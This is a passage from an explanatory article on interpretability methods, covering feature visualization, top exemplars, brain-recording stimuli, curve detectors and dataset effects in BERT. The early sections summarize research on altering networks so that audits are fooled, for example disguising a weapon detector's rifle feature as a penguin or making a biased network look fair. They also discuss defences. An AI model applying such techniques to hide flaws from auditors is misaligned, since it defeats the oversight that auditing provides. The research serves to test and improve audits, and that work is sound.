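More testing on photographs would have done little to reveal that either network had been altered. On 10,000 new photographs of ImageNet's classes, the altered ResNet-50 gave the same answer as the original every time, and the altered Inception V1 did so 99.5% of the time. On 5,878 photographs of objects outside those classes, the figures were 100% and 98.6%. Adversarial training gave little protection, since the second alteration also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and lowered its accuracy only from 63.9%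 to 63.8%.

Both alterations add parts to the network. An auditor could notice them, because feature visualization requires access to the weights and extra parts stand out in a standard design. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) avoided adding parts by changing only the values of the existing weights. They made the visualization of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The new images had the dog's eyes, the pattern of its fur and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's composition. The unit still separated wolf spiders from everything else almost perfectly, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

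This manipulation is less precise than the Mona Lisa one and reduces accuracy more. The loss depends heavily on the size of the network. In a set of 16 small image classifiers, the narrowest and shallowest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the four widest lost between 2 and 5. Today's networks are much larger than any of these, so their size is unlikely to protect them from this manipulation. Newer visualization methods may not prevent it either. In a vision transformer whose "broccoli" unit the researchers had altered, images made with MACO also looked more like sea lions than broccoli.

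The researchers also trained a weapon detector with a flaw that somebody might want to hide: it classified assault rifles as harmless. They then found the direction in the network's internal state that represented assault rifles. Before the manipulation, the feature's visualization clearly showed a rifle, so an auditor who saw that the feature pushed the detector towards "not a weapon" would have found the flaw. Afterwards the visualization showed a penguin, and it would seem reasonable for a penguin feature to count against a weapon. The feature still detected rifles as well as before.

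### Changing the top photographs

Natural exemplars are real images, but someone can still manipulate which images activate a neuron most strongly. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* by further training AlexNet, an early image classifier.

They began by replacing all the top photographs of a single channel, which lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the channel still did the same job, because deleting it altogether lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. They therefore manipulated all the channels of a layer at once, since deleting them all would ruin the network. In the fifth layer, the top photographs of the channels they displayed were almost entirely new, usually with a different theme, and accuracy fell by less than half a point, to 56.2%.

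To see how much of each channel's behaviour remained, they compared its ranking of a large set of images before and after, using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The average correlation $\tau$ in the fifth layer was 0.53, so about three quarters of the pairs kept their order. Reversing the other quarter is a much larger change than the manipulation needed, since moving ten images from the top of a list of 1.28 million to the bottom would reverse fewer than one pair in 50,000. Some channels changed far more, with correlations near zero, and for those the new photographs may accurately represent the changed channel.

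In a more targeted version, the researchers pushed photographs of goldfish toward the top of every channel in the layer. For many channels, a few or all of the top ten photographs were then of goldfish. The average correlation was higher, at 0.65, so this version better shows that top photographs can hide what a channel mostly does.

The optimized images for these channels barely changed. One still suggested that its channel responded to cats, although most of the channel's top photographs were goldfish. A person comparing the two would at least have noticed the mismatch. Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that optimized images are more robust, because they had not tried to change those images.

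They also tried to make a biased network look fair. They chose 200 units related to people and altered the network so that men and women were more evenly represented in the units' top photographs. For one unit, a measure of gender balance in the top 30 photographs almost doubled. But the network's decisions remained about as unfair as before. For example, the gap between how often it recognized male and female baseball players fell only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

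Unlike in the goldfish case, the units' activations had become less dependent on gender across their whole range, not just at the top, so the new photographs represented the units accurately. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the network's decisions were fair because its units looked fair.

### Changing both at once

The cat and goldfish example gives a reason to distrust a unit when its two kinds of evidence disagree, but manipulation can also make them agree. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) showed this with ProxPulse, a method that changes the top photographs and the optimized images together. Most channels in the altered layer ended up sharing the same top photographs and nearly the same optimized image, and the networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

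The ranking results are more mixed. The table shows the share of image pairs that kept their order, calculated from the reported correlations for AlexNet, which had an original accuracy of 56.5%.

| Layer | What changed | Pairs in the same order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Top photographs replaced | 77% | 56.2% |
| Fifth | Goldfish pushed to the top | 83% | 56.3% |
| Fifth | Photographs and optimized images (ProxPulse) | 87% | 56.0% |
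| Fourth | Top photographs replaced | 77% | 56.2% |
| Fourth | Photographs and optimized images (ProxPulse) | 36% | 55.7% |

In the fifth layer, ProxPulse replaced both kinds of evidence while leaving the ranking more intact than the earlier attacks had. In the fourth layer and the ResNet-50 layer tested, most pairs switched order, so the channels' own behavior had changed. Only the fifth-layer result is good evidence that both methods can misrepresent a unit at the same time.

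Bareeva and colleagues also tried ProxPulse on their wolf spider unit and got much worse results. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.0% or 58.5%, depending on the setting, and by their main measure of similarity, the new visualizations were no closer to the Dalmatian than the original ones. They were comparing ProxPulse with their own method, and on a single output unit instead of a whole inner layer. Still, the small losses in the original paper can't be assumed to hold for every network and unit.

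Circuits, a third kind of evidence, resisted manipulation better at first. A circuit is the part of a network that contributes most to a given channel, and one way to find it is to remove connections that matter little. Nanfack and colleagues found that ProxPulse left most of a fifth-layer channel's circuit in place. When they cut the network down to 30% of the relevant weights, the channel's optimized image again looked much as it had before the attack. They then designed a second attack that successfully targeted circuits, so the circuits had apparently survived the first attack only because it was not aimed at them.

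### Why the extremes are easy to change

Both methods show only what activates a unit most strongly, and the network's ordinary behaviour barely constrains that. Nine photographs are 0.0007% of ImageNet's training images, so a network can respond to them quite differently with almost no effect on its accuracy. An optimized image is not in the dataset at all, so good performance on photographs constrains a unit's response to it even less. Anyone who retrains a network can therefore choose which images activate a unit most strongly, as long as the unit's other responses stay useful to later layers.

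A random sample of photographs is much harder to manipulate in this way, because the guarantee in the previous section holds even if someone has altered the unit to deceive.

### Looking further down the ranking

Random samples contain few inputs that activate a rare feature, so the practical defence is to sample from a wider band of strong activations. Bareeva and colleagues tested a version of this by checking the top photographs for their own altered networks. The nine highest-ranked test photographs still mostly showed the right object or animal for both the rifle feature and the wolf spider unit. About 91 of the top 100 photographs for rifles and 72 for wolf spiders stayed in the top 100 after the attack. The number of photographs on both the before and after lists, divided by the number on either, was 0.84 for rifles and 0.56 for wolf spiders.

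The number of photographs examined matters. After the attack, the photograph that activated the wolf spider unit most was a Dalmatian, but no other Dalmatians appeared in the top 100. A researcher who looked only at the top photograph would have taken it as confirmation of the false visualization. In some of the other networks, the attack substantially changed the highest-ranked photographs, but the researchers report that sampling from a wider range of high activations often recovered the original concept.

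They had designed the attack to leave responses to photographs unchanged, so this was a fairly easy test for the defence. ProxPulse would be a harder test. Broader sampling should help against it too when most of a channel's ranking survives, as in AlexNet's fifth layer. The check also needs suitable test data, and Bareeva and colleagues expect it to work less well on off-distribution inputs. A mismatch between photographs and optimized images also doesn't prove tampering, because the two often disagree in networks that nobody has tampered with.

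### Who could do this

All of these attacks require someone who can change the model and has a reason to hide something, so they are irrelevant to most research, in which people study networks that they or a trusted source trained. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario may rarely be plausible and that most developers mean well. The altered networks are also not evidence that unaltered ones mislead anybody. That evidence comes from the layer-by-layer comparison and the experiments with people.

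The attacks do matter when an outsider audits a model, such as a regulator examining a company's product. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not reliable for such audits, although earlier researchers had recommended it. They expect that auditors will easily detect any particular trick once they know about it, and that a developer can then modify it. An auditor is better off testing a unit on inputs that the developer could not predict.

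The developer of a network should not supply the inputs used to interpret it. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered the photographs used to label a network's units without changing the network itself. By changing fewer than 10% of the images, too slightly for a person to see, they changed the labels of more than 80% of the units in the higher layers. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny changes to a text can alter which sparse autoencoder features are active while the language model's own activations stay nearly the same.

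An auditor who collects fresh photographs can avoid deliberate corruption, but some of the instability it exploits will remain. Srivastava and colleagues found that faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range, changed up to 28% of the labels in a deep layer when a program wrote free descriptions of the top images. When a program chose labels from a fixed list, about 6% changed. Part of the difference may be due to wording, since the test for free descriptions counted a switch from "plants" to "green grass" as a change. An auditor could identify labels that are too fragile to rely on by relabelling each unit using slightly noisy copies of the same photographs.

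## Designed and optimized stimuli in brain recordings and in the study of curve detectors

Neuroscientists, like AI researchers, can study a neuron with natural or synthetic stimuli. They can record how fast it fires while an animal looks at photographs or at images made for the experiment. They have far less time with each neuron than AI researchers do. According to Xiao and Kreiman, a typical experiment tests a neuron with between 100 and 10,000 images. Even at 100 × 100 pixels, with each pixel either black or white, there are about $10^{3010}$ possible images.

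### The dispute over natural scenes

Two essays in the December 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* took opposite sides on the use of natural stimuli. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are vital. The field aims to understand how the brain processes what an animal meets in its environment, so researchers need to know how neurons respond to natural stimuli. Most existing ideas came from simple stimuli, such as bars and striped gratings, in which the experimenter varies a few properties at a time. These may never trigger some of what a neuron does in real life.

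Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, agreed that the visual system evolved to process natural images and that a good theory must predict responses to them. They objected to using natural images to build the theory. The properties of a natural scene are correlated in complicated ways, so when a neuron fires, the experimenter can't tell which property caused it, as with the bird and the branch in the first section. Statistical methods can correct for the correlations, but only by assuming something about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

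Rust and Movshon also appealed to the history of research on V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The standard model of the 1980s treated a V1 neuron as one or two filters that respond to a particular pattern of light and dark. By 2005, researchers had added several mechanisms to the model, including adaptation to contrast and suppression by whatever surrounds the part of the scene the neuron responds to. Rust and Movshon pointed out that all of these mechanisms had been discovered with artificial stimuli, but this is less decisive because most experiments had used such stimuli.

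Rust and Movshon's best argument is a thought experiment in which a model includes every known mechanism and still fails to predict responses to natural scenes. The failure shows that something is missing, but testing more natural scenes won't reveal what it is. To find out, the experimenter has to design stimuli that test one candidate mechanism at a time. Rust and Movshon made an exception for higher visual areas, where nobody knew the circuitry, and wrote that natural images might be the best or even the only way to begin there.

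In *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, Victor (2026) explains why simple stimuli become less useful deeper in the brain. If a neuron just adds up its inputs, an experimenter can measure its response to each of a set of basic patterns and calculate its response to any combination. Neurons further from the eye don't just add up their inputs. Many also respond to so few images that a set of random patterns will almost never include one of them, while natural images are more likely to. Victor sees computer-generated images as a middle ground between simple stimuli and natural images, since the rules that produce them are simpler than the physical processes behind a real scene.

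Researchers may find natural images that activate a neuron without being able to say what the images have in common. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

### Letting a monkey's neurons guide the search

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used XDream, the gradient-free method described earlier, on six macaques. They recorded from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where some neurons respond mostly to faces. Each experiment started with 40 random grey textures. The monkey looked at a fixed point while each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and a program ranked the images by how much the neuron fired. The ten best went into the next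 round unchanged, along with 30 new ones. This continued for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours. In between, the monkey saw reference images of faces, body parts and places, and some line drawings.

The researchers ran 46 experiments, some on single neurons and some on small groups. In 45 of them, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the session, almost always increasing. The researchers also compared the strongest response to any synthetic image with the strongest response to any reference image. The synthetic images produced a significantly stronger response in 24 experiments, and the natural ones did in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

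The highest of many noisy measurements tends to exaggerate the response, and the monkeys saw many more different synthetic images than reference images. A repeat test of one neuron is therefore more convincing than the overall count. Two days after the search, the researchers retested that neuron with 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each round, presenting each image 10 to 12 times. The synthetic images from late rounds again produced the larger responses.

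The natural and synthetic images gave consistent evidence about this neuron. Three searches on different days each produced a synthetic image of a brown shape topped by a smaller, rounder, pinkish-brown shape with dark spots. Five of the ten best natural images showed a monkey's head and torso. The subject is easy to recognize in the photographs, and the synthetic images suggest which colours and shapes matter. Some of the synthetic detail, however, may come from the generator's training on photographs.

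In one of the few experiments where natural images drew stronger responses than synthetic ones, the most effective were photographs of an animal caretaker wearing a protective mask and gown. The difference was only four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the highest response. Ponce and colleagues argue that the synthetic image was still useful because it showed the relevant features without the incidental ones. They also found that a new image's similarity to the synthetic images helped predict how these neurons would respond to it. The theorems about extremes imply that nobody could have guaranteed this in advance.

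### Optimizing on a model, then testing the brain

Instead of searching without a gradient, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, built a substitute for the brain that has one:

1. On the first day, they showed a mouse 5,000 photographs and recorded the responses of more than 2,000 neurons in V1.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, and used gradient ascent on the network to make an image for each of 150 neurons.
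3. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

They did this for 750 neurons across five mice and compared the optimized images with three other kinds of stimulus. The first was the neuron's linear filter, the pattern it would respond to most if it only added up its inputs. The second was a Gabor patch, a set of stripes that fades at the edges and the classic designed stimulus for V1. The third was the best of 5,000 new photographs, shown either whole or cropped to the optimized image's size and position.

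| Alternative stimulus | Neurons tested | Responded more to the optimized image | Significantly more to the optimized image | Significantly more to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, whole | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparisons with Gabor patches and photographs come from a single mouse. For 87 of the 150 neurons, responses to the optimized images and to cropped photographs did not differ significantly. The optimized images closely resembled the best crops. By the model's estimate, an average of two photographs in 5,000 each produced more than three quarters of the response to the optimized image. This gap is much smaller than the tenfold gap that Borowski and colleagues found in Inception V1. One likely reason is that Walker and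 colleagues gave all the optimized images the same brightness and contrast and matched the contrast of the cropped photographs to them, so neither kind could produce a stronger response just by having higher contrast.

The Gabor result counts against Rust and Movshon's description of V1 as an area where the exploratory stage was over. The optimized images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes that few experimenters would have thought to draw. Walker and colleagues also reversed the recommended order by building their model from natural images and testing it with artificial ones. However, the newer standard model that Rust and Movshon defended allows more filters than the model that predicts Gabor patches, and mouse V1 may differ from the cat and monkey V1 used in much of the classic work.

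In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a similar approach in macaques. They recorded from V4, an area between V1 and inferotemporal cortex, and predicted its responses from one layer of an artificial network. Victor reports that their optimized images drove neurons beyond the range of responses that natural images produce. He adds that other work with generated images has found substantial differences between real V4 neurons and the models of them.

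### Measured and predicted responses in people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used a model of brain responses to choose natural images and make synthetic ones that it predicted would produce the strongest responses, and measured responses to both. Two regions, a face area in the anterior temporal lobe and a body area in the fusiform gyrus, responded more to the synthetic images. Images made with a model of the participant's own brain also produced stronger responses than those made with a model of a group or of somebody else.

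Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, brought the method closer to ordinary feature visualization. They ran film clips through Inception V3, a network trained to classify images, and fitted a weighted sum of about 78,000 of its activations to each voxel's response to the same clips. These weights act like an extra layer, so a voxel becomes an output unit that gradient ascent can maximize. Images optimized for voxels in face areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for one scene area contained scene-like elements.

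They then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Images based on the average of four people's models also worked in four new people, significantly in three regions. These measured responses show that the images were specific to their targets. The experiment did not include photographs, so it can't show whether optimized images produce stronger responses than natural ones.

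Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, compared an optimized image with a photograph, but only using a model's predictions of brain responses. TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses across the whole cortex from the activations of a network trained on video. They optimized still images for seven regions, maximizing each region's predicted response minus the average over the rest of the cortex. For the fusiform face area, the predicted response to the optimized image was 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face.

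The responses came from a model, and no one was scanned. The ratio is easy to misread because the comparison was with one portrait, whereas Walker and colleagues used the best of 5,000 photographs, and because the scale is relative, with zero as the average response. The ratio is 3.6 when measured from the model's response to random noise (−0.020).

Gradient ascent on a model finds the image with the highest *predicted* response, and a prediction can be high because the model is wrong about that image. Bladon and Bent describe their results as adversarial super-stimuli. When they let the optimizer use colour, it added a fine, noise-like texture that raised the prediction slightly, to 0.343. Walker and colleagues could check for such errors because they measured the mouse's responses to the optimized images. Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with those responses.

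The TRIBE v2 study is more informative as a test of the model. The optimized images grew coarser and more complex from V1 to V4, as the known properties of those areas would suggest, and the images for the face area had facial features in all five runs. Bladon and Bent used no natural-image prior, so those features can't have come from a generator that had learned to draw faces. But they swapped one face into their main figure because it was the clearest the method had produced. The images for a region that responds to places showed only parallel lines and no recognizable scene.

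### Three kinds of evidence about curve detectors

In an artificial network, researchers can combine all of these methods on the same unit, with no limit on recording time. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Detectors* (2020) with ten units in a middle layer of Inception V1 that each seem to respond to curves at a different angle. Curves suit these methods because, unlike dogs' heads, they are easy to draw.

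The researchers started with feature visualization. Every optimized image showed a curve, even when they added a term that rewarded variety. They took this as evidence that the curve itself causes the activation, and that the units don't respond about equally to something unrelated. The images also had unexpected short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers could not explain conclusively. The lines may reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, or they may be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

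The optimized images did not show what happens at lower activations, so the researchers drew random dataset images from across the whole activation range of unit 379. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines gave values near zero. Curves rotated by more than 45 degrees gave the most negative values, which the network replaces with zero. Looking only at the strongest activations would have been misleading, because many of those images were clocks.

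Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The groups matched the activations well, and strong activations almost always meant a curve. But strong activations are very rare. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To judge how much the weak cases matter, the researchers weighted each activation by its size. If $P(a)$ is how often activation $a$ occurs and $P(c \mid a)$ is the share of images at that level in group $c$, the group's share of the unit's total output is

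$$\text{share}_c = \frac{\sum_a a\,P(a)\,P(c \mid a)}{\sum_a a\,P(a)}$$

An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the output.

The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noisy images. To support this, they visualized which units in the previous layer had activated unit 379 on each image, and found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This is weaker evidence than the blind sorting, because the visualizations are optimized images made from the units that feed a curve detector, so they might look curved whatever was in the photograph.

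Natural images also don't come labelled with a curve's angle or radius, so the researchers drew curves and varied both systematically. Some of these drawings activated a unit by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average dataset image. The units responded to a wide range of radii but were sensitive to angle, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Drawings of two straight lines meeting at a corner activated the units less, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner off. Rust and Movshon recommended this kind of test, in which only one property changes at a time.

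The drawings also revealed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the units' activation by several standard deviations, which neither of the other methods had shown. The units are therefore less dependable than a set of tidy examples suggests.

In tests with drawn curves, unit 4a:406 in the next layer misleadingly appeared to detect upward curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Dataset images showed the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant, which explained the extra responses. Drawn curves alone would have given an experimenter no reason to consider these objects.

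### The missing angles

A *tuning curve* is a graph of how a response changes as one property of the stimulus changes. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by the same group of researchers, also includes them for another family of units. Each of the ten curve detectors had a tuning curve with a single bump around the unit's best angle. Together the bumps covered most of the circle but left two large gaps. Double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two very different angles, partly filled these gaps.

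*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the missing angles. Some of its features closely matched the known curve detectors. In tests on the same kind of drawn curves, others responded at angles that no single unit covered. Top-ranked photographs would have been a poor way to find this, because they show what each unit responds to, not which angles no unit covers. Gorton did use photographs to check that features were consistent, with the photographs sampled from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation.

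The autoencoder split one double curve detector into three features. Two responded to a single curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on having many features active at once. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and that of each single-curve feature rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but a stronger penalty changes what any autoencoder learns, so it doesn't prove that the network itself keeps the two curves separate. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its cases as examples, without testing how common they are.

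## How natural exemplars depend on the dataset and the activation range

In the study of curve detectors, dataset images explained the extra responses of unit 4a:406 only because the dataset contained cups and pans viewed at a slant. A list of natural exemplars includes only what is in the dataset, and only from the top of the unit's activation range. Either limit can produce a tidy description that is wrong or badly incomplete.

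### One neuron, four datasets

The best-known case is neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked text from several datasets by how strongly it activated this neuron. The top examples from each dataset showed a different pattern, which would have been convincing on its own. The top questions from the website Quora asked what particular songs meant. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the top sentences from online novels, somebody took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

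The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four datasets:

| Dataset | Sentences | Some patterns found among top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | Relationship advice, school exam questions, nested quotes |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Military conflict, population statistics, etymology |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | School districts, Olympic facts, legal language |
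| Online novels | 198,085 | Quoted speech, flirtation, medieval Europe |

BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and wrote down any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

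| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators rarely agreed that random sentences had a pattern, so they were not just imagining the patterns in the top sentences. But the patterns often changed with the dataset, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. The number of neurons this average covers is unclear, because the counts for the four datasets add up to only 25 sets of sentences.

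One cause is that the datasets differ. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using BERT's 768 numbers. Activation strength often differed too. The activation ranges of a neuron's top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more than any of the ten from the other. Changing the dataset therefore often meant looking at a different part of the neuron's range.

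### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- *Global*: mathematical sentences become more and more common along some direction, wherever in BERT's internal space one starts.
- *Dataset-level*: such a direction exists, but it works only in the region that one dataset's sentences occupy.
- *Local*: mathematical sentences form a cluster, but they don't become steadily more common along any direction.

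To look for the first two kinds, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of those orders are a steady rise or fall, so chance alone would produce a steady change in about 1.7% of cases. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs changed steadily, but only about 1.6% did so in the same direction in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce across four datasets, so BERT has some global directions, although most of the relationships in one dataset did not hold in the others. The words that most often changed steadily included "can", "is" and "that", which a reader would be unlikely to notice as the theme of ten sentences.

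Local concepts explain why the top ten look coherent even when the direction has no general meaning. If $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ are the internal states for two sentences and $v$ is any direction, then

$$|\langle \phi(x), v\rangle - \langle \phi(y), v\rangle| \le \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y)\rVert \, \lVert v \rVert$$

Sentences that are close together in the internal space have similar activations along every direction. If one member of a tight cluster ranks near the top, others probably will too, and the researcher sees a theme in the top-ranked sentences.

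Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether a neuron's top sentences were about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but both scores are so low that it is hard to say how many patterns it accounts for. Outliers also contributed. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the themes still changed between datasets when the researchers left out the most distant 10%.

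Shone and Dunlap list this instability among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons, and suggest looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead. In one example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" when a prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An existing automated label, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. Exemplars from security manuals and from sermons would suggest two unrelated meanings, although the neuron does the same thing in both. So if a unit's theme changes between datasets, the exemplars from each were incomplete, but the unit may still have a single function. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test what neuron 221 does to BERT's output.

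### Random directions as a control

In BERT, random directions had patterns as often as neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same thing for images in 2013. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated one random direction shared an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. In AlexNet, the photographs that most activated a random direction also seemed to share a theme. They concluded that a layer's information lies in its internal space as a whole, and that single units have no special role.

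Earlier researchers had looked at rows of top images and judged random combinations of units to be as interpretable as single units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this claim with a stricter measure. Its method, Network Dissection, uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts and other concepts, and compares the outlined area with the area where a unit is strongly active. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Replacing AlexNet's units with random combinations of them significantly reduced the number of interpretable units, and the same happened in a second network. Single units in these networks are therefore more interpretable than random combinations, a difference the rows of top images had not revealed.

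Researchers should compare a unit's top inputs with those of random directions in the same layer, without telling the annotators which is which. Only the difference counts as evidence about the unit. For BERT's neurons, there was no difference, so the exemplars gave no reason to prefer a neuron to any other direction. The neurons may still be meaningful, because a random direction is a mixture of neurons and picks up some of what they respond to.

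Another control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The main result of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) implies that a good score from an automated metric is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### The same units with two sets of images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a scene classifier. They labelled 123 of its neurons twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from the Pascal dataset. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons.

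| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (score) | Label from Pascal (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

The first two neurons show that some disagreements are mild. Some of the others may respond to both concepts, for example to pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because the concept from one collection usually scored below the method's usual cutoff of 0.04 in the other. But a rare concept can't score well even if the neuron responds to it perfectly. If a neuron is active on 0.5% of all pixels and horses cover 0.01%, the score for horses is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, even if the neuron is active on every horse. Concepts do differ greatly in frequency between the two collections.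 Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

The labels also depend on which concepts people outlined, so the comparison changes the set of possible labels as well as the photographs. In that respect, it is a less direct test than the one with BERT, where annotators could write anything.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each collection to find directions for the same 32 concepts. In both collections, the directions separated images with a concept from images without it fairly well. Yet the two directions for a concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They recommend choosing images similar to those the network was trained on.

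### Below the top nine

An invented example shows how the range causes trouble even with a perfectly representative dataset. Suppose that a feature has an activation between 8 and 10 on 1% of passages, all about law, and between 5 and 7 on another 5%, all about sport. It is inactive on the rest. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the 1,000 about law come first in the ranking, followed by the 5,000 about sport. A researcher who reads the top nine, or even the top 900, will call it a law feature. But five sixths of the passages that activate it are about sport. Sport also accounts for most of the feature's total activation. Taking 9 and 6 as typical values, its share is

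$$\frac{5 \times 6}{5 \times 6 + 1 \times 9} = 77\%$$

In a collection with no legal text, the same researcher would call it a sport feature. The difference in labels would look like a dataset effect like the one found in BERT, although the feature behaves the same way in both collections.

Even if strong activations affect the model most, the top nine examples are a tiny and possibly unusual part of them, since 3% of a corpus of 10 billion tokens is 300 million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses the effect of strong activations to defend top examples of SAE features, and Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. In the invented example, the sport passages reach more than half of the maximum activation, so they are not weak either.

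How much weaker activations matter also depends on the model. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same rise in error as the limit for 23 open models. Within that limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. These tests rank the neurons active on one token, whereas a list of exemplars ranks the inputs to one neuron, so the tests give only indirect evidence about which inputs a researcher can safely ignore.

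### Whether features keep their meaning at lower activations

*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured how well descriptions of SAE features fit the activating text at different activation levels. For each of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0, if the description was irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it cleanly identified the text. The descriptions fit the strongest activations very well and weaker ones less well.

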